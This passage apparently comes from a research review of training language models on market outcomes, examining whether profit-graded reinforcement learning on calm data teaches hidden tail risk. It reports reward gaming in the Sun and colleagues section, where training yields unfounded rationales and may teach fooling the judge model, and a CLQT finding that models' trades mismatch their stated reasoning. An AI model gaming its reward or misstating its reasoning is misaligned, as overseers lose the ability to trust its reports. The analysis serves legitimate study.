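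Evidence from tasks other than forecasting also suggests that the choice matters most when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved open-ended writing, where a learned model gave noisy scores, but made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were exact.

These experiments support dropping standardization when outcomes are partly random, and Turtel and colleagues had already dropped it when training their forecaster. None of the experiments involved trading or included a loss 150 times the usual gain. Removing the division would restore the correct sign in the put-selling example, but only if the data contained crashes at their true frequency. With data from a calm period, training would still favor selling puts.

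### Rescaling in the optimizer

The rewards may undergo another rescaling in the optimizer, the procedure that turns them into changes to the model's parameters. The most popular optimizer is Adam. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of recent gradients, which are the changes that each batch of data calls for, and a running average v of their squares. It then moves the parameter by

learning rate × m/√v.

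A crash produces a large gradient, but that gradient also raises v, which shrinks the step. Two settings, β₁ and β₂ (unrelated to market exposure), control how long past gradients affect m and v.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, proved that Adam can move steadily in the wrong direction for this reason. In one of their examples, the gradient is C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is the positive number δ, but when C is large enough, Adam behaves as if the average were negative. Setting C = 150 and δ = 0.51 gives a probability of 1.51/151, or 1%, and reproduces the put-selling example.

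Whether 150 is large enough depends on Adam's settings. An approximate calculation for one parameter, with one month of results per update and β₁ = 0.9, gives opposite answers for two common values of β₂. With β₂ = 0.95, a crash moves the parameter about 5 full steps toward cash, and the calm months before the next crash move it about 35 steps toward selling puts. With β₂ = 0.999, the crash affects Adam's running average of squared gradients for much longer, so the steps in calm months stay small and the parameter drifts slowly toward cash. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used 0.95. Ye and colleagues also used 0.95.

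A longer memory does not solve the problem in general. Heilman and Mohanty prove that for any fixed settings, some sequence of gradients makes Adam move in the wrong direction, even if the large gradient is only slightly more than twice the size of the small ones. The result also covers the widely used optimizers AdamW and Muon. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so the steps in calm months cannot grow back after a crash. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

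Training for GPT-3 and Llama 2 also used gradient clipping, which caps the size of a whole update. If each update covers a single month, training favors selling puts whenever the cap keeps a crash month's update less than 99 times as large as a calm month's, the same threshold as for capped rewards.

In real training, each update usually combines many prompts. If those prompts come from many independent months, the update averages the crash with the calm months before Adam or the cap can shrink it. The single-month calculation is more accurate when the prompts all come from the same few weeks, because a crash then affects the whole batch.

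## Language models trained on market results

Several research groups have trained language models on real outcomes, and their results show how far these predictions hold. Saqur (2024), in *What Teaches Robots to Walk, Teaches Them to Trade too*, called the approach "Reinforcement Learning from Market Feedback" and borrowed ideas from training four-legged robots to cross unfamiliar ground. Saqur also pointed out that a robot can practice in many simulated landscapes, while a market has only one real history.

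Three later projects give enough detail to check what their models could learn from that history.

| | *Trading-R1* | Sun and colleagues | Turtel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model |
| What the model decides | one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy | which Chinese shares to buy | the probability of an event |
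| Main reward | agreement with a label based on price moves | ten-day return minus the index and costs | negative Brier score |
| Training data | January 2024 to May 2025, except the test months | July 2024 to June 2025 | 10,000 prediction-market questions and roughly 100,000 generated ones |
| Test data | June to August 2024 | July to October 2025 | 1,265 later questions |

None of these models could sell options or borrow money, so the runs can show whether outcome grading makes a model take more ordinary market risk, but not whether it leads a model to sell puts.

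### Ratings for American shares

The training data for *Trading-R1* cover 12 large American companies, such as Nvidia and JPMorgan, and two index funds. For each security on each of about 354 trading days, the developers made 20 versions of the available news and figures, which gave about 100,000 examples. The 20 versions share one outcome. The labels depend on prices up to 15 days ahead, and the whole window contains only about 24 separate periods of that length.

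To make a label, the developers take a security's returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days and divide each by its recent volatility. They then combine the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the returns are 2%, 6% and 6%, and the matching volatilities are 2%, 4% and 6%. The combined signal is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.25.

If a signal is among the highest 15% for the security, the correct answer is "strong buy". The published reward table then gives a model 1 for answering "strong buy", 0.75 for "buy", −1.50 for "hold" and −2.25 for "strong sell".

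The lowest 3% of signals get the label "strong sell". A model that answers "buy" on such a day gets a penalty of 1.75, whether the share falls by 8% or 50%. Dividing by volatility can shrink the signal further in a crisis, when volatility is high.

An earlier version, which the developers abandoned because training was unstable, did use the size of each share's return relative to the market. But it capped the reward for large moves "to prevent tail moves from dominating learning". It penalized calls in the wrong direction more heavily than it rewarded correct ones, but beyond the cap the penalty did not grow with the loss.

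The developers also set the thresholds so that 47% of the final labels are "buy" or "strong buy" and 15% are "sell" or "strong sell", because American shares have tended to rise. Each share's thresholds come from its own record, so these percentages would stay the same even if the share fell throughout the window.

The effect on a model that knows nothing depends on how one reads the reward table. The table's caption says that rows are the model's answers, which makes a mistaken "strong sell" costlier than a mistaken "strong buy". The accompanying text says the opposite. The average reward for always giving the same answer is:

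| Answer given every time | Table as printed | Rows and columns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| Buy | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Hold | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Sell | −0.92 | −0.86 |
| Strong sell | −1.33 | −1.31 |

As printed, the reward trains an uninformed model to buy. If the table is swapped, "hold" and "buy" score almost the same. The labels are also inconsistent, because the text describes future returns but the published algorithm computes past ones. If the developers ran the algorithm as printed, they rewarded the model for recognizing trends already visible in its input.

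The window includes two sharp falls in share prices, in early August 2024 and in April 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs. The market recovered fairly quickly both times. The training data includes April 2025 but not August 2024, which is in the test period. The "strong sell" label applies to only about 11 days per security over the whole window, so one bad fortnight could account for most of them.

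Training on data from after the test period also makes the test less realistic. The model learned from news and prices up to May 2025 before making decisions for the summer of 2024. The label thresholds also come from the whole record.

The developers tested the model on six of the securities and reported results for partly trained versions as well. These are simple averages across the six:

| Version | Return over three months | Largest drawdown |
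|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen-4B | −1.1% | 3.8% |
| Trained on written examples only | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning only | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Full training | 5.0% | 3.1% |

Full training raised returns without deepening the average drawdown, even though the test included the August fall, but drawdowns increased for Nvidia and Meta. These results show no sign of hidden tail risk, but a brief fall followed by a quick recovery is a weak test for it. The comparison also has no buy-and-hold baseline, so we can't tell how much of the return came from a rising market.

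The table also cannot separate the effect of rewards from the effect of imitation. The written examples were built to support the outcome labels, and in the last stage the developers kept the model's own answers for further training if they had predicted the direction correctly. The model could therefore have learned to imitate answers that were right by luck. The paper acknowledges a "structural long bias" from training on large companies, especially those connected to AI, during a bull market.

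### Chinese shares in a rising market

Sun and colleagues gave their model a daily summary of financial news and one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for companies recovering from trouble. The model chose a few shares, and a program weighted them by company size. The model could not bet on a share's price falling. Sampling eight answers for each style produced 120 portfolios per trading day, all affected by the same ten days of market news.

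The training year included a steep rally after China announced economic stimulus in September 2024 and the tariff sell-off of April 2025. The market was much calmer during the four-month test, when the CSI 300 index gained 17.9% and never fell more than 4.2% from a peak.

Sun and colleagues compared the untrained model with a version trained only on returns and two versions also rewarded for sound reasoning. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs with different random seeds, five for each trained version.

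| | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Drawdown, China | Return, US | Drawdown, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.9% | 3.31 | 4.2% | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Untrained model | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 2.79 | 9.8% ± 1.2 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 5.1% ± 0.9 |
| Returns only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 3.03 | 10.9% ± 0.1 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 5.6% ± 0.4 |
| Returns plus a fixed reasoning bonus | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 3.07 | 12.0% ± 0.4 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 5.9% ± 0.5 |
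| Returns scaled by reasoning quality | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 3.04 | 12.0% ± 0.1 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 5.4% ± 0.8 |

Training on returns alone raised the return in China by five percentage points and the drawdown by one. The increase in drawdown is smaller than the untrained model's variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that training increased risk. The untrained model already had most of the lead over the index. All four versions had lower Sharpe ratios than the index in both countries.

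Sun and colleagues tested the same models on American shares without further training. Training on returns alone reduced the US return from 16.9% to 12.6%. More market exposure would explain the higher returns and deeper drawdowns in China, but a model that had simply learned to take more exposure should also have earned more in the rising US market.

Sun and colleagues believe the model memorized shares that had done well in China and then generated unfounded reasons for choosing them. A separate model scored the reasoning at an average of 0.90 out of 1 before training and 0.44 afterwards. The rate of unsupported statements rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. Betting on past winners can pay well during a rally, but it can also carry the risk of a sudden reversal. The test period contained no such reversal.

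The spread across seeds shows how much the results change when training starts from different random numbers, but not how much they would change in a different market period, because every run used the same four months. With a ten-day holding period, those months contain only about eight separate market outcomes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method over several full market cycles.

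### A reward for sound reasoning

Sun and colleagues checked the model's reasoning to try to stop it from learning from luck. For each chosen share, a program finds the relevant passages in the news the model was given. A judge model then scores three things: whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the passages. The average of these scores, s, is between 0 and 1.

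The simpler version adds 2s to the return. The other version multiplies the return r by a factor that depends on whether the trade made money:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise.

A gain of 4 becomes 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with none. A loss of 4 stays at 4 with perfect reasoning and becomes 8 with none. Losses need their own formula because multiplying every return by s would reward bad reasoning on losing trades. When Sun and colleagues tried that, the reasoning score fell to 0.58 on losing trades, compared with 0.71 on winning ones.

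The check worked as designed. In China, the scaled version raised the reasoning score to 0.97 and cut unsupported statements to 0.1%. But drawdowns grew from 10.9% to 12.0%, a difference much larger than the spread between runs.

The formula itself could encourage some of that risk. When the reasoning is perfect, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. In the put-selling example, the average reward for a well-argued sale would be

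0.99 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.015,

compared with a true average of −0.51. If the rare loss were 120, selling puts would still lose 0.21 a month on average, but the reward would be +0.285. This can't be the whole explanation for the deeper drawdowns, since the version with a fixed bonus doesn't change the balance between gains and losses and had almost the same drawdown.

A more basic problem is that a bad bet can have a well-supported explanation. In their mathematical argument, Sun and colleagues assume that lucky profits come with poor reasoning and that the noise in returns follows a normal distribution. A put seller can truthfully write that the market is calm, that the premium is attractive and that most such options expire worthless. Each statement fits the evidence and supports the decision. The judge would have to assess how large the rare loss could be, but none of its three scores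 covers that.

Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a fixed point, before the model had fully converged. They leave open whether longer training would teach it to fool the judge.

### Bets on prediction markets

Turtel and colleagues trained their model to forecast events listed on Polymarket, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. They used each training question once, in chronological order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. All the test forecasts came after the last training question had resolved.

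The best version averaged seven forecasts per question and had a Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market's own prices. Turtel and colleagues then simulated buying one share on each of the 1,265 test questions, betting on the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it otherwise. Each share cost one cent more than the quoted price to allow for fees. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12%.

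The reported totals suggest that most of the model's bets lost and that the winners more than made up for them. The average bet cost about 34 cents, and a total payout of $485 means that about 485 bets won, or 38%. A strategy with hidden tail risk would instead look like buying heavy favorites, since a share bought at 95 cents usually earns 5 cents and occasionally loses 95. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than prices implied. When the market was highly confident, the model did no better than chance.

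Correlation between the bets is harder to rule out, because Turtel and colleagues did not analyze it. If the bets were independent, the standard error of the total profit would be at most about $17, and a $52 profit would be unlikely to come from luck. An average correlation of only 0.01 would raise the standard error to about $64, which is more than the profit. The 1,265 bets would then provide only as much information as about 93 independent ones.

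That would take clustering equivalent to groups of about 14 bets that always win or lose together. Groups of two would raise the standard error only to about $24. The example questions include one on how often Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at a press event and one on a quarterback's rushing yards in the Super Bowl. These two are largely unrelated, but Polymarket often lists many questions about the same event.

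Training may not account for all of the profit. OpenAI's o1, a larger model without this training, made $39, and the 14-billion-parameter model made some money even before training. The simulation used the last quoted price, which a real trader might not have been able to get.

### Rewarding a forecast and rewarding a trade

Training rewarded the model for accurate probabilities, which is safer than rewarding it for profitable bets. The bets in this simulation tested the model after training.

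A Brier reward is highest, on average, when the forecast equals the event's true probability p, so exaggerating does not pay. A trader who buys K shares at price m has an expected profit of

K(p − m).

This reward depends on p only through the gap between p and the price, and it grows with K. As long as the gap looks positive, the best choice is the largest bet allowed. If a calm period makes a losing strategy look profitable, a profit reward will favor using that strategy as heavily as possible.

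A separate program can also make the trading decision based on a model's forecast. In the put-selling example, the model would estimate the chance of a crash, and the program would sell puts only if that estimate was below the break-even rate of 0.66%. The size of the loss is in the program's settings, so the model does not have to learn it from the reward.

Calm data also affect forecasts much less than they affect trading strategies. Over 24 months without a crash, forecasting zero beats forecasting 1% by a total of 0.0024 in Brier score, while selling puts beats holding cash by 24. The forecasting advantage is tiny next to the average loss of 0.190 on a single question in Turtel and colleagues' test, so other questions would dominate training. Standardization would enlarge small differences and so remove much of this protection.

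The protection is also fragile, because the program starts selling puts if its forecast drifts from 1% to 0.6%. Turtel and colleagues found much larger errors. With standardized GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. In one case the model reasoned that an outcome was extremely unlikely and then gave it a probability of zero. Without standardization, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%, though some answers contained gibberish or switched into Chinese. In a later version with more training data and penalties for such text, the share was 13.1%.

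*FutureWorld* extends this kind of training to live events. Each evening the system gives a model up to 500 questions about the next day, and a day later it uses the answers to update the model. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training. Live questions prevent a model from relying on memorized answers, but eight days is a very short period. The system also discards questions whose answers are not available on time, which made up about 36% of all questions during one five-day period. If a crisis delays results, the discarded questions could be the most informative.

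### The missing experiment

A short search of research preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment that trained a language model to sell options or trade with borrowed money and graded it only on a calm market period. Trading firms may have tried this privately. The central claim, that such grading leads a language model to take on hidden tail risk, therefore lacks a direct public test.

Some projects come close to training language models on market results, but they train a separate component instead. *M3FT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies trading in cryptocurrency futures with borrowed money. Its language models only interpret market data, and their parameters do not change. Smaller networks choose the positions and are trained on trading results, with penalties for drawdowns, excessive borrowing and forced liquidation. The training data run from January 2021 to May 2024,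 a period that includes the cryptocurrency crash of 2022. In *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (Darmanin and Vella, 2025), a language model writes strategies to guide a separate trading algorithm, which is trained with reinforcement learning.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes six months of real trading by language models with borrowed money. Training on that record is planned but has not yet been done. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which models trade options under realistic collateral rules. They tested existing models and did not train any, but their simulator could be used to train a model on its trading results.

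The experiment would also be relevant to existing products. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) studies language models that trade options and cites the rules of Alpaca, a broker that AI models can connect to. Alpaca rejects uncovered option sales but lets customers sell puts if they hold enough cash to buy the shares. This keeps customers from owing the broker money, but they could still lose most of that cash in a crash.

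A first version of the experiment could use simulated prices, so that the researchers know the true odds and the model can't have memorized the outcomes. They might generate 20 two-year histories of the put-selling example, in which any crash hits every asset at once. About 16 would contain no crash. They would train a separate copy of the same model on each history, reward it by profit, and let it choose how many puts to sell. The main measures would be how many puts each copy sells in new months, compared with the model before this training, and what those sales would earn under the true odds. The sample size would be the number of histories, not the number of labels.

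Several comparisons would help explain the result:

- Copies trained on a long record with crashes at their true frequency would show whether the calm window is to blame or the algorithm itself.
- Copies trained with random rewards would show how much behavior changes through training alone.
- A version with a rare loss of 50 would make selling puts the right choice, so a model that had merely learned to refuse every option would not pass.

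The researchers should also vary whether the prompt states the odds. If it doesn't, a model that sells puts after calm months may be making a reasonable mistake. If the prompt states the 1% chance of losing 150, the model has enough information to reject the trade, and a shift toward selling would show that the reward had led the model to sell despite that information. Asking each copy for the probability of a crash would show whether training had changed its estimate of the risk or only its choices.

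The experiment could also contradict the claim. A language model's earlier training data includes accounts of failed option sellers, so the model may avoid selling puts from the start. If all eight answers in every group hold cash, their rewards will be identical and GRPO will not teach the model to sell, however profitable selling would have been. The researchers would therefore need to record how often the model sells puts before GRPO training.

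## How off-the-shelf language models behave in trading tests

Researchers have run many trading tests on language models that were not trained on market results. The models receive prices and news, usually from a past period, and manage a simulated portfolio. The researchers record the trades as well as the profits, so these tests can show which habits a return-based grade would have rewarded. They also give some idea of how much risk a model takes before anyone trains it on outcomes.

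### The same models in different markets

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, gave 13 models $100,000 each and let them trade 20 large American stocks once a day from March to June 2025. Eight of the models earned more than a portfolio that bought equal amounts of all 20 stocks and held them. In two other test periods, every model did worse than that portfolio from January to April, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked last among the models in the first of these periods and first in the second.

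Portfolios of unusually risky shares would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues did not measure exposure. In the March to June test, every model had a smaller drawdown than buy-and-hold, which suggests the portfolios were not unusually risky. Luck may also explain some of the change in ranking. GPT-OSS-120B's returns varied the most between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the best and worst models were only 5.3 points apart. The test also excludes trading costs.

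A test that changes a model's instructions gives clearer evidence about risk. In *PORTBENCH*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) asked ten models to invest in shares, bonds, commodities and other assets for a conservative, a balanced or an aggressive client. In the rising market of 2024, the conservative portfolios returned an average of 10.0%, with an average drawdown of 7.1%, while the aggressive ones returned 16.5%, with a drawdown of 11.8%. All ten models earned more when investing for the aggressive client, and nine also had a higher Sharpe ratio. Grading on 2024 results would therefore have favored the aggressive portfolios, even after adjusting for risk.

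In the falling market of 2022, nine of the ten models earned lower returns when they invested for the aggressive client. But in the 2020 window, which contained the COVID crash, all ten earned higher returns for that client because prices recovered before the window ended. The quick recovery hid the cost of the risk, as it did for Lo's put-selling fund in 1998.

Another reason the Sharpe ratio was unreliable in 2022 is that more volatility can raise it when the average return is below the risk-free rate. For example, a portfolio that trails the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10% has a ratio of −1.0, while one that trails it by 12 points with a standard deviation of 20% has a ratio of −0.6. Five models had a higher ratio with the aggressive client, although four of them earned less and had deeper drawdowns.

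Zhao and colleagues also compared each portfolio with an equal split across all the assets. The models had the higher Sharpe ratio in 90% of cases in 2015–16, 77% in 2020, 0% in 2022 and 50% in 2024. The 30 cases in each window depend on the same market, so they are far from independent. The models made decisions monthly in 2024 and weekly in the other windows, which may account for some of the differences.

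A small drawdown in a good year did not guarantee a small one in a crash. Among the balanced portfolios, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drawdown in 2024, at 6.56%, and the largest in the COVID window, at 22.19%. But the other nine models stayed within the limit for a balanced client in all three crisis windows. The portfolios held 73 assets on average, but they were less diversified than they looked because they put extra weight on assets that tend to move together. Spreading the money evenly within each type of asset would have lowered estimated volatility by 8.5%.

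### Impressive records from short windows

Some published results were measured only during a rally. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) surveys 12 trading systems, each made up of several cooperating language models. One of them, TradingAgents, has a reported Sharpe ratio between 5.60 and 8.21, compared with 1.94 for Lo's put-selling fund. The TradingAgents figures cover three shares, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, from January to March 2024, when all three were rallying. Nguyen and Pham think trend-following alone could explain these results.

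They also list five standards for a credible test, including realistic trading costs and more than one kind of market. None of the systems they scored met more than two. FinMem, an older single-model system, had a reported gain of 23% on Microsoft shares. When other researchers included trading costs and moved the test window slightly, the gain became a 22% loss.

One alternative to grading outcomes is to grade how a model makes decisions. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) ran five models through a year of simulated trading and scored them on criteria such as whether they overreacted to volatility and whether their trades followed from their own analysis. The model that scored best on decision-making did not have the best Sharpe ratio. After trading costs, the models beat defensive portfolios but did not clearly beat the index.

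Qu and Chen also found that the models' portfolios often did not match their stated analysis, both in the simulation and in four weeks of live trading with imaginary money. A developer who reads a model's reasoning may therefore misjudge its positions. This complicates reasoning checks like the one Sun and colleagues added to their reward, although their check does test whether the decision follows from the reasoning. A language model did some of the scoring in CLQT, so the measured size of the mismatch depends partly on that judge.

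### How much of the return was market exposure

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of where returns come from. Six models traded shares in 56 large American companies over three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and a rising market from January to November 2026. They made decisions about once a week and saw each headline only after it was published. Wang showed the models real company names and dates in some runs and disguised them in others.

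Wang split the return from each of 91 runs into alpha and the parts explained by exposure to the market and to three investing styles: small companies, growth companies and recent winners. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, measured by the absolute size of each part. No run had a statistically significant alpha.

A single run could hardly have produced a statistically significant alpha, because the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year and only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is a better test. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced each share a model traded with a random one from the same industry. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where the 50th would mean no skill.

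The runs with disguised names show how the market determined which models looked good:

| Model | Return, 2026 | Exposure, 2026 | Return, 2022 | Exposure, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | 0.59 | +0.4% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | 0.35 | −3.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | 0.59 | −5.3% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | 0.70 | −8.4% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | 0.23 | +1.4% | 0.01 |
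| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −1.6% | 0.25 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | 1 | −18.6% | 1 |

The two models with the least exposure came last in 2026. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, came first in 2022, when it made only four trades and held almost all cash. Across the six models, the correlation between exposure and return was about 0.75 in 2026 and −0.51 in 2022. Six models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but one would expect the sign to change if returns mostly reflect exposure.

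### Cash, borrowing and the crash of 2020

All six models had less exposure than the index, which is evidence against a general tendency to take hidden risks. On an average day they held 57% of their money in shares in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020, with the rest in cash.

The models became even more cautious during the crash. On February 19, 2020, when the market peaked, they held an average of 69% in shares. They had cut this to 14% by the low on March 23, and held only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A model graded on its return for all of 2020 would have lost points for these sales. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year, more than any of the models.

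This trading pattern is roughly the reverse of the one used by Lo's second fund, which imitated a put seller. A trader who sells as prices fall and buys back after they rise imitates the owner of a put, paying repeated small costs for protection against a deep fall. In runs that began the crash with at least 90% in shares, two of the models lost about 16% between the peak and the low, while the index lost a third.

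Several features of the test encouraged caution. The models began with only cash, which earned interest, and nothing in the prompt told them to stay invested. The prompt also labelled the state of the market with terms such as "risk-off", which could have prompted them to sell. The test also disguised names and dates. In 38 of 43 comparisons, a model took more market exposure when it saw the real ones, by 0.21 on average. The two models that Wang also tested without headlines cut their holdings just as sharply in 2020, so the headlines do not explain those sales.

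In a smaller study, Wang gave three models the opportunity to take more risk. Their accounts could hold positions worth up to twice their capital, and the prompt explained this. No model borrowed to take larger positions. Price movements between decisions pushed the largest total position to 125% of capital, but on average the accounts used only 47% of their capital.

A grade based on returns could reward or punish the same caution, depending on the year. In another experiment, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash. This raised its return by 11.9 percentage points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. In both years, the instruction mainly reduced how much the model held in shares.

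### Models that paid for options

Luo and colleagues tested eight models on trading options, which none of the tests described so far allowed. They used their option simulator with market data from 2025. One task gave a model $50,000 to trade options around the quarterly results of 24 companies. Another gave it $100,000 to trade options on an S&P 500 fund, with at most a week to expiry, on 102 separate days.

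The results resembled the reverse of a put seller's record, with frequent losses and occasional large gains. All eight models had a negative median return in both tasks, and 38 of the 43 extreme results were gains. On the daily task, GPT-OSS-120B lost at least 3.2% on half of the days, but a few large gains raised its average to +0.14%. That average became negative with realistic trading costs, so it is not evidence of a good strategy.

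An option loses value as its expiry approaches if nothing else changes. This time decay costs the buyer money and earns the seller money. It cost all eight models money, between $625 and $3,108 per company announcement and between $98 and $271 per day on the other task, so on average they were all net buyers of options.

The tasks' rules explain much of this. The task on company results did not let a model sell an option without buying another to limit the loss, and the daily task listed the same kinds of position. Both tasks allowed spreads, which combine a bought and a sold option. Some spreads collect a premium at the start and have a limited loss, so the models had some room to become net sellers, but none could have taken the position in the put-selling example.

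A third task asked the models to earn extra income from a portfolio that already held 10,000 shares of a company or fund. They could sell calls against the shares or sell puts backed by cash, but they traded only calls. The rules discouraged selling puts, so this may not reflect a reluctance to sell them. A model's total exposure could not exceed that of the original shares, and selling a put adds exposure. A model that still held all the shares therefore had to reduce its exposure before selling a put, for instance by selling calls.

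Selling calls against shares also has the same payoff as selling puts backed by cash. If a share is worth S when the option expires and the call has a strike price of K, the owner has

S − max(S − K, 0) = K − max(K − S, 0).

The right-hand side is cash of K minus the payoff of a put, the same formula as for the risky bond earlier. All eight models therefore ended up with a put seller's payoff on the shares they had sold calls against. This is weak evidence about their preferences, because the researchers had given them the shares and asked for income.

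In 2025, a return-based grade would have discouraged selling volatility through call options. The five assets in the task rose by between 19% and 78%, and a call seller gives up gains above the strike price. Seven of the eight models earned less than they would have by holding the shares. Grading on returns in a rising market can therefore train a model to avoid selling calls, even while it makes selling puts look safe.

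### The cost of being insured

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to protect the same shares by buying puts. The table compares the average results across the five assets with simply holding the shares, in percentage points.

| Model | Difference in return | Reduction in largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.05 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −6.15 | 3.80 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −6.20 | 1.79 |
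| MiniMax-M3 | −6.34 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | −7.25 | −0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −7.86 | 6.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −13.02 | 8.33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | −13.65 | 9.19 |

The three models that reduced drawdowns most had the three lowest returns. Llama is a doubtful case because it held fewer shares than instructed for much of the year on four of the five assets, which would also have reduced its drawdowns. But the other two show the same trade-off. The model that reduced drawdowns most had the lowest return, so a developer who graded only returns would have ranked it last.

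The puts gained value when prices fell sharply early in 2025, but the models kept buying protection after the market recovered and lost those gains. If the test window had ended at the market's low point, the same purchases would have received much better grades.

### Choosing a model by its return

In these tests, the models held a lot of cash, did not borrow when they could, and were net buyers in the two tasks where they chose their own option positions. The tests therefore do not show a shared habit of selling volatility. The models may behave differently when they are free to sell uncovered puts, or when a prompt asks for steady income without supplying any shares. But if a model started selling puts heavily after its developers had graded it on market results, the training would be a more likely cause than an existing habit.

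Developers could also introduce the habit by keeping only the most profitable of several runs. In Wang's results for 2026, such a choice could have rewarded the only two of 31 runs that beat the S&P 500, both of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. One earned 14.3% with an exposure of 0.90, the highest in the study. The other earned 16.1% with an exposure of only 0.35, so the market's rise explains little of its return. An earlier run of the same model, with the same random seed and nearly the same code, had earned 1.5%.

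## Tests of rewards meant to expose hidden losses

Developers can make a rare loss affect the reward before it happens by choosing a score that penalizes large losses more heavily, adding crashes to the training data, or reducing the reward to account for market exposure or the price of insurance. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly on small neural networks that hedge options or pick shares. Economists have worked for longer on the closely related problem of how to pay fund managers for skill without also rewarding them for gambling.

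### Scores that punish large losses

Goetzmann and colleagues, who showed how selling options inflates a Sharpe ratio, went on to design a score that resists such tricks. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), they show that managers can game popular scores even when trading costs are high. Their replacement averages a power utility function over a fund's returns, so each further percentage point of loss lowers the score by more than the one before. Breaking Down Finance's *Manipulation Proof Performance Measure (MPPM)* gives a formula that, without its misprints, is

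Θ = 1/((1 − γ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − γ)].

Here T is the number of returns, Δt is the length of each period in years, rₜ is the fund's return and fₜ is the risk-free rate. A higher γ penalizes losses more. Θ is the guaranteed yearly return above the risk-free rate that an investor with risk aversion γ would accept in place of the fund's record.

The formula uses percentage returns, so the put-selling example needs a figure for the seller's capital. The table assumes an interest rate of zero and a γ of 3.

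| Rare loss | Capital | Average yearly return | Θ at the true odds | Θ in a window with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 300 | −2.0% | −13.9% | +4.0% |
| 50 | 300 | +2.0% | +1.3% | +4.0% |
| 50 | 100 | +5.9% | −6.3% | +11.9% |

The score works well when crashes occur at their true frequency. It rejects the losing strategy and accepts the profitable one if the seller has enough capital. It also rejects the profitable strategy when the seller has only 100 in capital, although the average return is then three times as high. In a calm window, Θ is positive in every row and highest for the seller with the least capital.

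"Manipulation-proof" means that a manager without information cannot raise the expected score by trading. Like the unbiasedness of realized returns, this property concerns averages over all possible windows. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that the measure penalizes tail risk, but its estimate of that risk has to come from the returns in the record. A developer using Θ as a reward would also have to cap the penalty, because a fund that loses everything scores minus infinity. If the cap is too tight, selling puts looks profitable again.

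Expected shortfall considers only the worst outcomes. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, defines it in two steps for a random loss L and a confidence level α, such as 95%:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ α,

ES_α(L) = the average of L, given that L ≥ VaR_α(L).

The first quantity, 95% value at risk, is the loss that separates the worst 5% of cases from the rest. In the put-selling example, 99% of months bring a gain of 1, so this threshold is a gain of 1. A reward based on value at risk would therefore treat selling puts as safe even if the data contained every crash.

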